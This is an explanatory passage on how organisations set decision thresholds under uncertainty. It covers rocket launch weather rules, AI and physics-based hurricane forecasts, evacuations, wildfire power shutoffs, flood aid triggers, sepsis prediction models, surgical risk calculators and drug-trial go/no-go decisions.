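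An officer must be "clear and convinced" that the weather violates none of the ten rules before giving a "go". If the evidence is unclear, the answer is "no-go". The burden of proof was reversed with Columbia, when engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger.

### Why forecasts come first and observations last

In the days before a launch, the weather officers publish a probability of violation, which covers the lightning rules and some of the launch provider's own limits, such as those on surface wind and temperature. It leaves out high-altitude wind shear, solar activity and sometimes the weather where recovery teams will pick up the rocket or crew, so the chance of launching is lower than the forecast suggests. If the probability of violation is 20% and wind shear has an independent 10% chance of stopping the launch, the chance of acceptable weather is 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

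A high probability of violating the launch rules doesn't make an attempt dangerous, because the officers will check the rules again before liftoff. The forecast instead helps the team avoid wasting money on attempts that are likely to be stopped. Suppose an attempt costs 1 million and launching that day is worth 3 million. The attempt pays on average if the probability that a violation stops the launch is below 67%, since 3 × (1 − 0.67) is about 1.

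Some earlier steps do expose the rocket to danger. Central Florida Public Media's *How the US Space Force forecasts weather for rocket launches* lists limits for Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the moon:

| Stage | No-go conditions |
|---|---|
| Moving the rocket to the pad | More than a 10% chance of lightning within 20 nautical miles (37 km); more than a 5% chance of hail; expected sustained winds of about 40 knots or more; temperature below 4°C or above 35°C |
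| Fuelling | Sustained winds above 37 knots; a threat of lightning in the immediate area; air that is too cold |
| Launch | Lightning within 10 nautical miles (19 km) of the flight path; a path through or near a thick cloud layer |

Moving a large rocket takes hours, and the crew can't quickly bring it back indoors. A clear sky at the start is weak evidence about the weather later in the journey, so the team needs a forecast. At launch, the rocket climbs through the clouds within minutes, so current observations describe the relevant weather almost exactly, and using them avoids most of the forecast's error. Officers also have time during the countdown to check a fixed distance, but not to test whether a 2% forecast is calibrated.

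The 10% limit applies to lightning anywhere within 20 nautical miles, a circle of more than 4,000 square kilometres, and most lightning inside it would not hit the rocket. If one such occasion in 100 led to damage, the limit would mean a 0.1% chance of damage, and the team would be treating damage as about 1,000 times as bad as a delay. If lightning anywhere in the circle counted as the harm, the limit would imply that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

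Fixed rules have drawbacks too. Lightning 9.9 nautical miles from the flight path stops a launch and lightning at 10.1 does not, even though the danger is nearly the same. The rules also don't account for how much a particular delay would cost.

### AI tools for launch weather

Pultarova reports in *Google-inspired AI model improves Cape Canaveral space launch weather forecasts by 50%* that around 16% of launches from the area are scrubbed. Some of those rockets might have been damaged if they had flown, so this figure is not a false alarm rate. A better forecast could still reduce scrubs by helping teams choose a different day, since officers approve launch windows 48 to 72 hours ahead.

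The company Atmo has supplied the officers with forecasts from a neural weather model since 2023. Its developers say the model runs in about 10 seconds on one GPU, compared with three to nine hours for a typical forecast, and can use new measurements every few minutes. They also claim "up to 50% better predictions" of wind, temperature, humidity and other metrics. The 50% figure may be only the best result, and the claim does not cover electric fields or the chance of breaking a lightning rule. To judge whether the model improves its decisions, a launch team would need to know how often it correctly predicts rule violations and how often it raises false alarms.

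In *LaunchCast*, McClung and McGovern (2024) set out to predict lightning directly, both between clouds and from cloud to ground, using readings from ten weather towers near the Cape. Their design trains a model on data from 2017–2021 and tests it on data from 2022, which is a stricter test than a random split. They hoped to match an earlier study's lead times of 10 to 30 minutes, but their conference abstract gives no results. Half an hour's warning could help clear workers from a pad, but it would come too late to avoid the cost of fuelling.

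### What the 2025 hurricane record shows

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position of a storm's centre and the strength of its winds up to five days ahead. According to the National Weather Service (2026), NHC forecasters began using AI models in real time in 2025, having tested them with partners before relying on them for any operational decision.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the centre's 2025 Atlantic forecasts with the models'. The DeepMind column below gives the errors of the average forecast from Google DeepMind's ensemble, and the ECMWF column gives the errors of ECMWF's physics-based model.

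| Lead time | Official track error | DeepMind track error | ECMWF track error | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 38 km | 36 km | 41 km | 193 |
| 24 hours | 58 km | 49 km | 70 km | 170 |
| 48 hours | 91 km | 77 km | 121 km | 135 |
| 72 hours | 151 km | 123 km | 190 km | 103 |
| 96 hours | 211 km | 207 km | 234 km | 78 |
| 120 hours | 312 km | 321 km | 323 km | 59 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's lead from 12 to 72 hours as slight, although its error at 72 hours was 18% smaller than the forecasters'. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind led from 48 hours onward, by 27% at four days. Forecasts for the same storm share many of their errors, so the samples are effectively smaller than the number of forecasts. The comparison also left out the first storms of the season, which came before DeepMind's forecasts were available. The forecasters could consult the model,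 so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

Forecasts also have to arrive in time. A run of the main US physics-based model that starts from noon observations finishes at about 4 p.m., an hour after the NHC publishes its forecast. Forecasters therefore shift the previous run to match the storm's current position. A neural model runs in minutes, but DeepMind's model still needs a starting state from ECMWF's physics-based system, so some delay remains.

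### Predicting how strong the storm will be

DeepMind's lead did not extend to wind speed. Its average Atlantic error at 48 hours was 12.3 knots, compared with 13.1 for the official forecasts, and at 72 hours both were 14.6. The official forecasts were better at 12 and 96 hours. Five days ahead, the official forecasts were too low by an average of 8.8 knots, which matters to a county that must decide early whether to prepare for a major hurricane.

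Forecasters worry most about rapid intensification, when a storm's strongest winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. People who prepared for a weak storm may then have no time left to leave. To score forecasts of this, the NHC uses the critical success index:

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

The index gives perfect forecasts a score of 1 and ignores correct predictions that an event won't happen, so forecasters can't raise their score by never predicting the event. Finley's tornado forecasts would have scored 0.23. Over 2023–2025, the official forecasts caught a larger share of rapid intensifications than the models did and scored higher on the index. But the index treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, although few coastal counties would weigh them equally. DeepMind's model arrived only in 2025, so a three-year comparison provides little evidence about its performance.

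An evaluation of probabilities gave a more mixed result. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that DeepMind's ensemble was the best of the tested models at predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead in 2025, but struggled at shorter lead times. It would therefore be more useful for planning evacuations than for deciding when a crew should take shelter.

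In 2025, ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, forecast storm tracks better than the centre's physics-based model, but its wind forecasts had no skill compared with a simple baseline that uses past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour. Local 10 attributes much of the problem with the wind forecasts to the coarse ERA5 data used to train AIFS and to training that minimises average error, which together make its forecast hurricanes weaken too quickly. DeepMind added the recorded strengths of past hurricanes to its own model's training data.

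In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a separate correction for AIFS. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that, in a retrospective test on storms from 2025, the correction cut the model's wind error by about two-thirds, to around 11 knots, similar to DeepMind's. The correction covered only the deterministic version, so a port that took its probability of hurricane-force winds from the uncorrected AIFS ensemble could still badly underestimate the risk.

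*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested DeepMind's FGN and GenCast ensembles on storms from 2025. FGN gave the observed storm positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms, but both DeepMind ensembles forecast winds that were too weak at short and medium lead times. A port should therefore check the wind forecasts from the exact product it uses, even if the developer's track forecasts are excellent.

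### The 2026 season

DeepMind's lead in track forecasting grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's five-day track error was up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. DeepMind roughly matched the official forecast on wind speed, where HCCA, a blend of models that corrects for their past biases, did best.

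These figures are preliminary, and James Franklin, the former NHC official who compiled them, has worked with the developers. He and several NHC staff co-wrote *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), the basis for Google DeepMind's (2026) claim that its model gives forecasters "an extra day's worth of predictive accuracy". The NHC's own report for 2025 makes a large bias in the track figures unlikely. But the Atlantic provided little evidence in 2026, because only one of its ten named storms became a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

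That hurricane, Isaias, hit the Florida Panhandle near Destin on 9 October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary comparison by the company HurriLab. The physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi, and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's ensemble predicted the time to within a few hours and came closest on location. HurriLab's founder previously led the NHC's adoption of AI models, so he is not neutral, but the errors in the physics-based forecasts were too large for the choice of score to matter.

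Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports that Michael Brennan, director of the National Hurricane Center (NHC), told NPR that the official forecast of Isaias's strength was 20–40% more accurate than DeepMind's. Brennan also said that DeepMind had poorly forecast the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific. The NHC continues to blend several models because the best model over a season can be wrong about the next storm.

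### Why consistency matters

Suppose a county orders an evacuation when the chance of a damaging storm is above 10%, and four successive forecasts over 18 hours give 12%, 7%, 13% and 8%. If the county followed each one, it would order an evacuation, cancel it, order it again and cancel it again. Residents on the road would receive contradictory instructions, and many might ignore the next order.

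The county can avoid some of this by recalculating its threshold after the evacuation begins. Suppose evacuating costs 10 million and prevents a loss of 100 million, which gives the 10% threshold. Once the county has spent 6 million, cancelling saves only the remaining 4 million, so it should cancel only if the chance falls below 4%. It would order the evacuation at 12% and continue through the later forecasts.

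Forecasters can also reduce the jumps between successive predictions. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the official Atlantic forecasts for 2023–2025 were about as accurate at four and five days as TVCA, a leading blend of models, but changed less from one forecast to the next. Individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, NHC operations chief Dan Brown says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

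Smoothing improves a forecast if the jumps are mostly noise, because the average of several runs is then more accurate than the latest one. It does harm when a jump is real. Suppose the best estimate of a storm's track moves 90 km east and a forecaster closes a third of the remaining gap with each new forecast. The first three forecasts will have moved a total of 30, 50 and 63 km, so the third, issued twelve hours after the first, is still 27 km too far west. Forecasters can check for too little or too much smoothing by testing whether earlier changes predict later ones. Changes that usually reverse suggest the forecast is too jumpy, while a forecast that keeps moving in the same direction is adjusting too slowly.

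Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, shows why average error alone can't determine how to choose between forecasts. DeepMind's track error was much smaller than the official forecast's, but its predicted track jumped around before settling further east, while the official track moved east gradually. Local 10 reports that Franklin judged the official forecast to have found the right track sooner and to have been more consistent about timing. For Hawaiian officials deciding whether to act, that may have been more useful than a smaller average error over the whole storm.

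### How officials time an evacuation

County or state officials usually decide when to order an evacuation. They have to count back from the arrival of tropical-storm-force winds, which make driving dangerous well before the centre of the storm reaches land. If the winds are due at noon on Friday and officials need 6 hours to notify people and another 24 to clear the roads, they must give the order by 6 a.m. on Thursday. The National Hurricane Center gives them time for this by issuing a watch about 48 hours before such winds could arrive and a warning about 36 hours before.

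Okaloosa County, which includes Destin, ordered residents of its coastal zones to leave from noon on Thursday, 8 October. At the time, forecasters expected Isaias to make landfall between Friday night and early Saturday. The county asked visitors to leave earlier, by 8 p.m. on Wednesday, when Isaias was still a tropical storm (Mundo Now, *Tropical Storm Isaias Activates Evacuations in the Gulf*, 2026). By Thursday afternoon, officials had ordered evacuations in seven counties (Wood, *Officials have ordered evacuations along the Gulf coast in seven counties*, 2026).

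Oil companies began acting even earlier. By Wednesday they had halted about a quarter of the Gulf's oil production but evacuated only 8 of its 371 staffed platforms, according to CityNews' *Hurricane Isaias is expected to get stronger on its way to Florida* (2026). Companies that need more time to make equipment safe have to act on a less certain forecast.

An error in the predicted arrival time can be as harmful as an error in the track. If a county needs 30 hours to evacuate and the forecast puts the arrival of dangerous winds 24 hours too late, the county will start evacuating only six hours before the winds arrive. The physics-based ensembles' timing error for Isaias could therefore have been very dangerous if officials had relied on them alone.

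Officials also have to decide how far along the coast to extend the order. The NHC's forecast cone covers the probable track of the storm's centre. Its width comes from circles large enough to contain two-thirds of the errors in the NHC's track forecasts over the past five years. In 2026, the Atlantic circle for three-day forecasts had a radius of 176 km. By design, the storm's centre falls outside the circle about a third of the time, and damage can extend far beyond the centre.

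A place outside the cone can therefore still be at high risk. Suppose track errors are normally distributed in every direction, with two-thirds of them within 176 km, and a storm does serious damage up to 80 km from its centre. A town 176 km to one side of the forecast track, at the edge of the cone, has about a 19% chance of serious damage. At 250 km, outside the cone, the chance is about 7%. The port would close at either distance. Planners need local probabilities because the cone is based on the same past errors whether a storm is easy or hard to forecast.

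Better probabilities for storm tracks help most when protection is cheap compared with the loss. DeepMind's *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) found that the FGN model had higher relative economic value than GenCast at almost all useful cost-loss ratios. The gain was largest at low ratios and long lead times, conditions that fit evacuation decisions. However, the paper measured the value of predicting where a storm would go, and an evacuation also depends on the storm's strength, its flooding and whether people obey the order.

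### Cutting power to prevent fires

In dry, windy weather, an electricity company may switch off lines so that they can't start a wildfire. The company has to predict whether the wind will damage a line, whether the damage will ignite vegetation, and whether the fire will become too large to control. Suppose the chances of these steps on one circuit are 20%, 5% and 10%, each assuming the previous step has happened. The chance of an uncontrollable fire is then 0.1%. If each estimate is 50% too high, the combined estimate is more than three times the true chance.

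If an outage causes 3 million in harm and a catastrophic fire causes 3 billion, the threshold is also 0.1%. At that threshold, only one shutoff in 1,000 would prevent a catastrophe, so almost all of them would look needless afterwards, even with a perfectly calibrated model and the right threshold.

California's largest utility, PG&E, has made serious mistakes in both directions. In November 2018, it warned customers of a possible shutoff but decided against it. One of its transmission lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. In October 2019, PG&E cut power to well over a million people, but the Kincade Fire began at a high-voltage line that it had left on. The line that started the Camp Fire had also been outside the shutoff plan. Even a correct assessment of the weather may not prevent a fire if the decision rule leaves out the line that starts it.

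A power shutoff also hides what would have happened without it, though less completely than a launch delay does. Crews inspect the lines before restoring power, and a branch across a wire suggests that the line might have sparked if the power had stayed on. But not every damaged line would have started a fire, and few fires become catastrophes. A company that counted every shutoff with damage as a hit would overstate its success.

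The company may also choose the wrong threshold because it can face enormous claims for a fire, while its customers bear most of the harm from an outage. If it counts only 0.3 million of the 3 million in outage losses, its threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and it will cut power far too often. A regulator can correct this by making the company count its customers' losses.

### Paying for aid before a flood

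Some aid organisations give people money before a flood so that they can move livestock, buy food or leave. The organisation agrees in advance on a trigger, such as a given chance that a river will exceed a certain level, and releases the money automatically when a forecast meets it. The forecast can come from a physics-based river model or a neural network. Google's public flood forecasts, which use neural networks, extend up to seven days ahead.

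A false alarm wastes less here than at the port, because poor families can still use the money. Suppose a payment of 1 million does 0.7 million of good if no flood comes, while keeping the money for a later emergency would do 1 million. A false alarm then loses 0.3 million of good. If a flood does come, paying early does 2 million of good and paying late does 1 million, so a miss loses 1 million. Paying early therefore does more good on average when the chance of a flood is above 23% (0.3/1.3).

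The budget may require a higher threshold. If the fund can afford only one payment every five years, but the forecast exceeds 23% every other year, the money will run out. The organisation could raise the trigger until it would have been met in only a fifth of past years. This would control spending, but the organisation might then withhold some worthwhile payments.

The trigger must also leave time for delivery. If payments take three days to arrive and families need two more to use them, the forecast must reach the trigger at least five days before the flood. A seven-day forecast allows two days for delays but produces more false alarms. Evidence about either choice accumulates slowly, because a flood that occurs on one river once in five years on average gives only about two chances per decade to count a hit or a miss.

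### Costs, experience and capacity

The thresholds differ because the organisations have different evidence and different limits on what they can do.

| Decision | Who decides | What mainly shapes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Launch through nearby clouds | Weather officers apply the lightning rules, and the launch team makes the final call | Experience and knowledge of electric fields |
| Move a rocket to the pad | Launch team | A fixed probability, which implies a ratio of costs |
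| Evacuate a coast | County or state officials | Time needed to clear the area, along with the risk to life |
| Cut power in fire weather | Electricity company | Fire and outage losses, if the company counts both |
| Release money before a flood | Aid organisation, under a trigger agreed in advance | Budget and delivery time |

Setting a threshold by weighing the losses from each kind of mistake works best when people can estimate those losses and check the predicted probabilities. People can do neither for the launch rules, so relying on cautious physical limits is reasonable. The case for such limits is weaker for decisions with many recorded outcomes, such as closing a port for storms, because staff could use the record to calculate a better threshold.

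Capacity limits constrain these decisions, but planners can change them. A county that adds buses or opens extra lanes can wait longer before deciding, as can a port that learns to close faster. An aid organisation with a larger fund can lower its trigger. If planners treated their present limits as the right balance of harms, they would overlook the benefit of such investments.

The rules also differ in how they respond to better forecasts. The NHC recalculates its cone every year from the latest five years of errors, and in 2026 most of the Atlantic circles shrank, by up to 8%. A launch rule that requires a fixed distance from lightning stays the same until someone revises it. This protects launch teams from an impressive but untested model, but it also means a proven improvement in forecasting won't reduce unnecessary delays at the final call unless someone gathers the evidence to change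 the limit.

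## Decision rules in hospitals and drug development

Hospitals apply decision thresholds far more often than launch teams do. In many American hospitals, software scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a cutoff. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Patients who wait longer for treatment are more likely to die, so a missed case can be fatal. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time and may also lead a doctor to order tests and antibiotics that the patient doesn't need.

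### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells the record software used in more than half of US hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the results were as follows:

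| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Most of the sepsis patients it caught had already received timely antibiotics, and only 183 had not. The model might therefore have sped up treatment for one in every 38 patients it flagged. By net benefit, following the alerts was better than checking everyone or nobody only for thresholds between about 5% and 12%.

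Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. A model built this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score, which is a form of leakage. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later evaluation in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when only predictions made before treatment began were counted.

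Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. Changing the threshold also can't improve the AUC. The model's weak performance wasn't limited to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results covering 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65.

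### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of a weighted sum, and each hospital system trains it further on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For a fair comparison, they found the cutoff in each system at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

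| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Cutoff that catches 60% | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The new version did better than the original everywhere. On the same patients, the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also gave useful warning before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis. Its warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

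These figures leave out some of the patients who most need a fast decision. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before that result was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they were counted as misses, the model would have caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

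The alerts may also have influenced the outcome used to judge them. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order them. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem with a silent trial of the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, covering 198,494 visits in 2024. The model's AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train it, 0.94 under the one used for US hospital quality reports, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Removing predictions made after doctors had ordered cultures or antibiotics hardly changed its performance, so it did not depend heavily on treatment decisions, as the original had. But even at the highest cutoffs, fewer than half of the flagged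 patients had sepsis, and the model had positive net benefit only at low thresholds. It is therefore better suited to prompting a quick check than to starting treatment on its own.

### Choosing the cutoff

Epic's scores run from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Once a hospital has used its own patients' data to estimate the risk at each score, it can set a threshold for each action based on the harms involved, low for a bedside check and higher for giving antibiotics.

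Researchers often choose the cutoff with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity instead, which implies a judgement about harms. Maximising the sum of the two treats a miss as (1 − *r*)/*r* times as bad as a false alarm, where *r* is the base rate. At Mass General Brigham, 2.9% of all visits involved sepsis, so the implied ratio is about 33 to 1. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% had sepsis, so the ratio is 9 to 1. The ratio falls because sepsis is more common in this group, but admission gives no reason to think that missing sepsis is less harmful.

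The best-balanced cutoff in that study was 9 for all visits, which caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of visits. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced cutoff was 18, which caught 69% of cases but flagged 36% of those patients. Both cutoffs flag too many patients for a ward team that has time to check only a tenth of them.

The workload also depends on whether one counts patients or alerts. A study that scores each patient once, usually by the highest prediction of the stay, can count an alert as correct even if it came days early. Wong and colleagues also measured how often sepsis occurred within 12 hours after a score above the cutoff, and found one case for every 21 to 35 such scores. If a nurse spent five minutes on each, finding one case at Michigan would take almost three hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would considerably reduce the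 number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

### Why one cutoff performs differently at different sites

The base rate explains part of the difference between hospitals, since more of the alerts are false where sepsis is rarer. Other factors must also matter, because MetroHealth had less than half of Michigan's sepsis rate, yet a larger share of its alerts were real. The model wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth, compared with 17% at Michigan. Michigan's patients came from a large specialist centre, where many patients have abnormal blood pressure or blood results for reasons other than sepsis, so those with sepsis stand out less. Patients there also stay longer, which gives the model more chances to raise a false alert. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan, compared with 11 at MetroHealth.

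The original model had shown the same weakness. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

Departments within one hospital can differ just as much. In the silent trial, the AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95% of the clinical variables it examined were significantly associated with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 38% in its intensive care unit. The contrast may be exaggerated, because departments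 with fewer patients produce fewer significant results even when the associations are equally strong. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine departments.

Each health system's version of the new model is trained on local patients, so a score of 20 in Oregon and a score of 20 at Emory come from effectively different models. A hospital that copies another health system's cutoff therefore has no reason to expect the same results.

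### Whether alerts save lives

Most studies measure only how accurate the predictions are. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care, and only three of them measured patient outcomes.

The randomised evidence shows mainly that alerts speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two trials. In the first, 598 emergency patients with sepsis received standard care, either alone or with a warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist. With the flag and message, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The pharmacist's involvement may explain much of the improvement, because the trial did not test the flag alone.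 In the second, at a Thai hospital, an alert based on machine learning raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but reduced the median time by only four minutes.

The larger claims about mortality come from non-randomised studies. The TREWS system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. When clinicians acted on its alerts within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. But clinicians may respond faster to patients with obvious infections than to those with several illnesses, who are more likely to die anyway. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after another emergency department introduced a deep-learning alert for nurses, but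 anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

Before-and-after studies of sepsis can also mislead because alerts make staff look harder for the condition. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 sepsis patients die each year. If an alert then leads staff to diagnose another 50 patients with milder sepsis, of whom 2 die, the death rate falls from 20% to about 15%, although the alert has saved nobody. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's original model.

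The largest trial with mortality as its main outcome tested a simple rule instead of an AI model. Researchers in Saudi Arabia introduced electronic sepsis screening to 45 wards in random order, covering about 60,000 adults. The system alerted the nurse and doctor when a patient met at least two of three criteria, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Critical Care Reviews gives almost identical raw death rates, 3.2% with screening and 3.1% without. However, every ward moved from no screening to screening, so the screened patients came later on average, and the trial continued into the COVID-19 pandemic. After the researchers adjusted for period and ward, screening reduced deaths, according to *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*. A hospital considering an AI model should therefore ask whether it does better than a three-criteria rule, since beating no screening at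 all is easier.

In a more recent study, RWJBarnabas Health, a group of 11 hospitals in New Jersey, used another Epic score to detect patients who were deteriorating for any reason. The system automatically called a rapid response team when a patient reached the highest risk level. *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The raw odds of death fell by 24%, but by only 18% after adjusting for patients' risk, so some of the improvement came from a change in the patients' risk. Cheng (2026) therefore describes an association in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*. The share of these patients' stays in which a team was called rose from 25% to 38%. The automatic call is still worth testing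 in a randomised trial because it removes one point at which staff can overlook a correct alert.

### Deciding whether to operate

A sepsis alert usually leads to a check that staff can stop at any time, but a surgeon can't undo an operation. When an elderly patient has a blocked or dying section of bowel, either operating or waiting may kill the patient, and the surgeon often has only hours to choose.

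American surgeons can estimate an operation's risks with a calculator from the American College of Surgeons. Bilimoria and colleagues built it from data on 1.4 million operations at 393 hospitals (*Development and Evaluation of the Universal ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, 2013). The user enters the planned procedure and facts such as the patient's age and illnesses, and the calculator returns probabilities of death and various complications. Its AUC for death was 0.94. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a machine-learning version trained on about five million records was somewhat more accurate than the regression method.

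The calculator's AUC of 0.94 partly reflects how varied the operations were. It is easy to predict that emergency bowel surgery in a frail adult is riskier than a hernia repair in a healthy one, and surgeons don't need help with that. The difficult decision is whether to operate on a particular frail patient, and a hospital would need to check the calculator's calibration on patients like that.

The calculator also estimates only the risk of dying with surgery, and the decision depends on the risk without it too. If a patient has a 25% chance of dying with surgery and a 60% chance without it, surgery is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to survive. If the chance without surgery is only 15%, that is a reason to wait. The records can't be used to estimate the risk without surgery because they contain only patients who had operations. They may also make surgery look too safe for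 the frailest patients, since surgeons probably turned down those who seemed least likely to survive. The surgeon has to estimate the risk without surgery and the effect of this selection, and the patient has to say how bad a long stay in intensive care or permanent disability would be compared with death.

A risk calculator may change surgeons' estimates of risk without changing whether they recommend surgery. In *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*, Sacks and colleagues (2016) gave 779 surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain, and randomly assigned about half of them to also see the calculator's estimates. For a patient whose bowel was losing its blood supply, the calculator's estimate of the risk of surgery was 25%. Surgeons without the calculator estimated 65% on average, and those with it estimated 44%. Yet across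 the four cases, the two groups were equally likely to recommend an operation. The surgeons may have thought the risk was still on the same side of their thresholds, or they may have decided on other grounds. In either case, a hospital can't assume that better risk estimates will change which operations surgeons perform.

### Gates between drug trials

Drug companies make slower go or no-go decisions, choosing before each phase of clinical trials whether to continue. Phase 1 trials test a drug's safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 trials test for signs that it works, and phase 3 trials are meant to prove that it works in hundreds or thousands of patients. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), a report by the industry association BIO, found that about 52% of drugs in phase 1 moved to phase 2, 29% of those in phase 2 moved to phase 3, and 58% of those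 in phase 3 moved to an application for approval. Regulators approved 91% of applications. Multiplying these rates gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering phase 1 reaches the market.

In the decision to start phase 3, continuing is the risky option, and the predicted event is that the drug fails. Suppose phase 3 costs 200 million and an approved drug is worth 1,000 million. Continuing then pays on average if the chance of approval is above 20%. The average drug at this stage has a 52% chance (0.58 × 0.91, calculated from unrounded figures), so the company needs strong evidence against a drug to justify stopping. Before phase 2, the chance of eventual approval is only about 15%, which is one reason companies run that cheaper trial first.

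To estimate the chance for a particular drug, statisticians combine the uncertainty about its effect with the uncertainty of the next trial. Let *m* be the best estimate of the effect, *τ* the standard deviation of that estimate and *s* the standard error expected in phase 3. If all the errors are normally distributed, the probability that phase 3 gives a statistically significant benefit is

Φ[(*m* − 1.96*s*) / √(*s*² + *τ*²)],

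where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a drug that improved a symptom score by 5 points in phase 2, with a standard error of 2.5, and a phase 3 trial large enough to reduce the standard error to 1.5. If the true effect were exactly 5 points, the trial would succeed more than 90% of the time. Allowing for the uncertainty in the phase 2 result lowers this to 76%.

Even 76% is probably too high, because companies take forward the drugs with the best phase 2 results, and some of those were lucky. If similar drugs have had true effects that average zero, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best estimate for this one falls from 5 points to 2.5. The probability of success is then 42%, which is still above 20%, so the company should continue. But a company that used the first figure for all its drugs would plan for far too many successes.

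### Criteria fixed in advance

People who have worked on a drug for years can usually find something encouraging in a disappointing trial. A trial that tests a useless drug on ten independent outcomes has a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. Companies therefore write down the criteria for continuing before they see the results.

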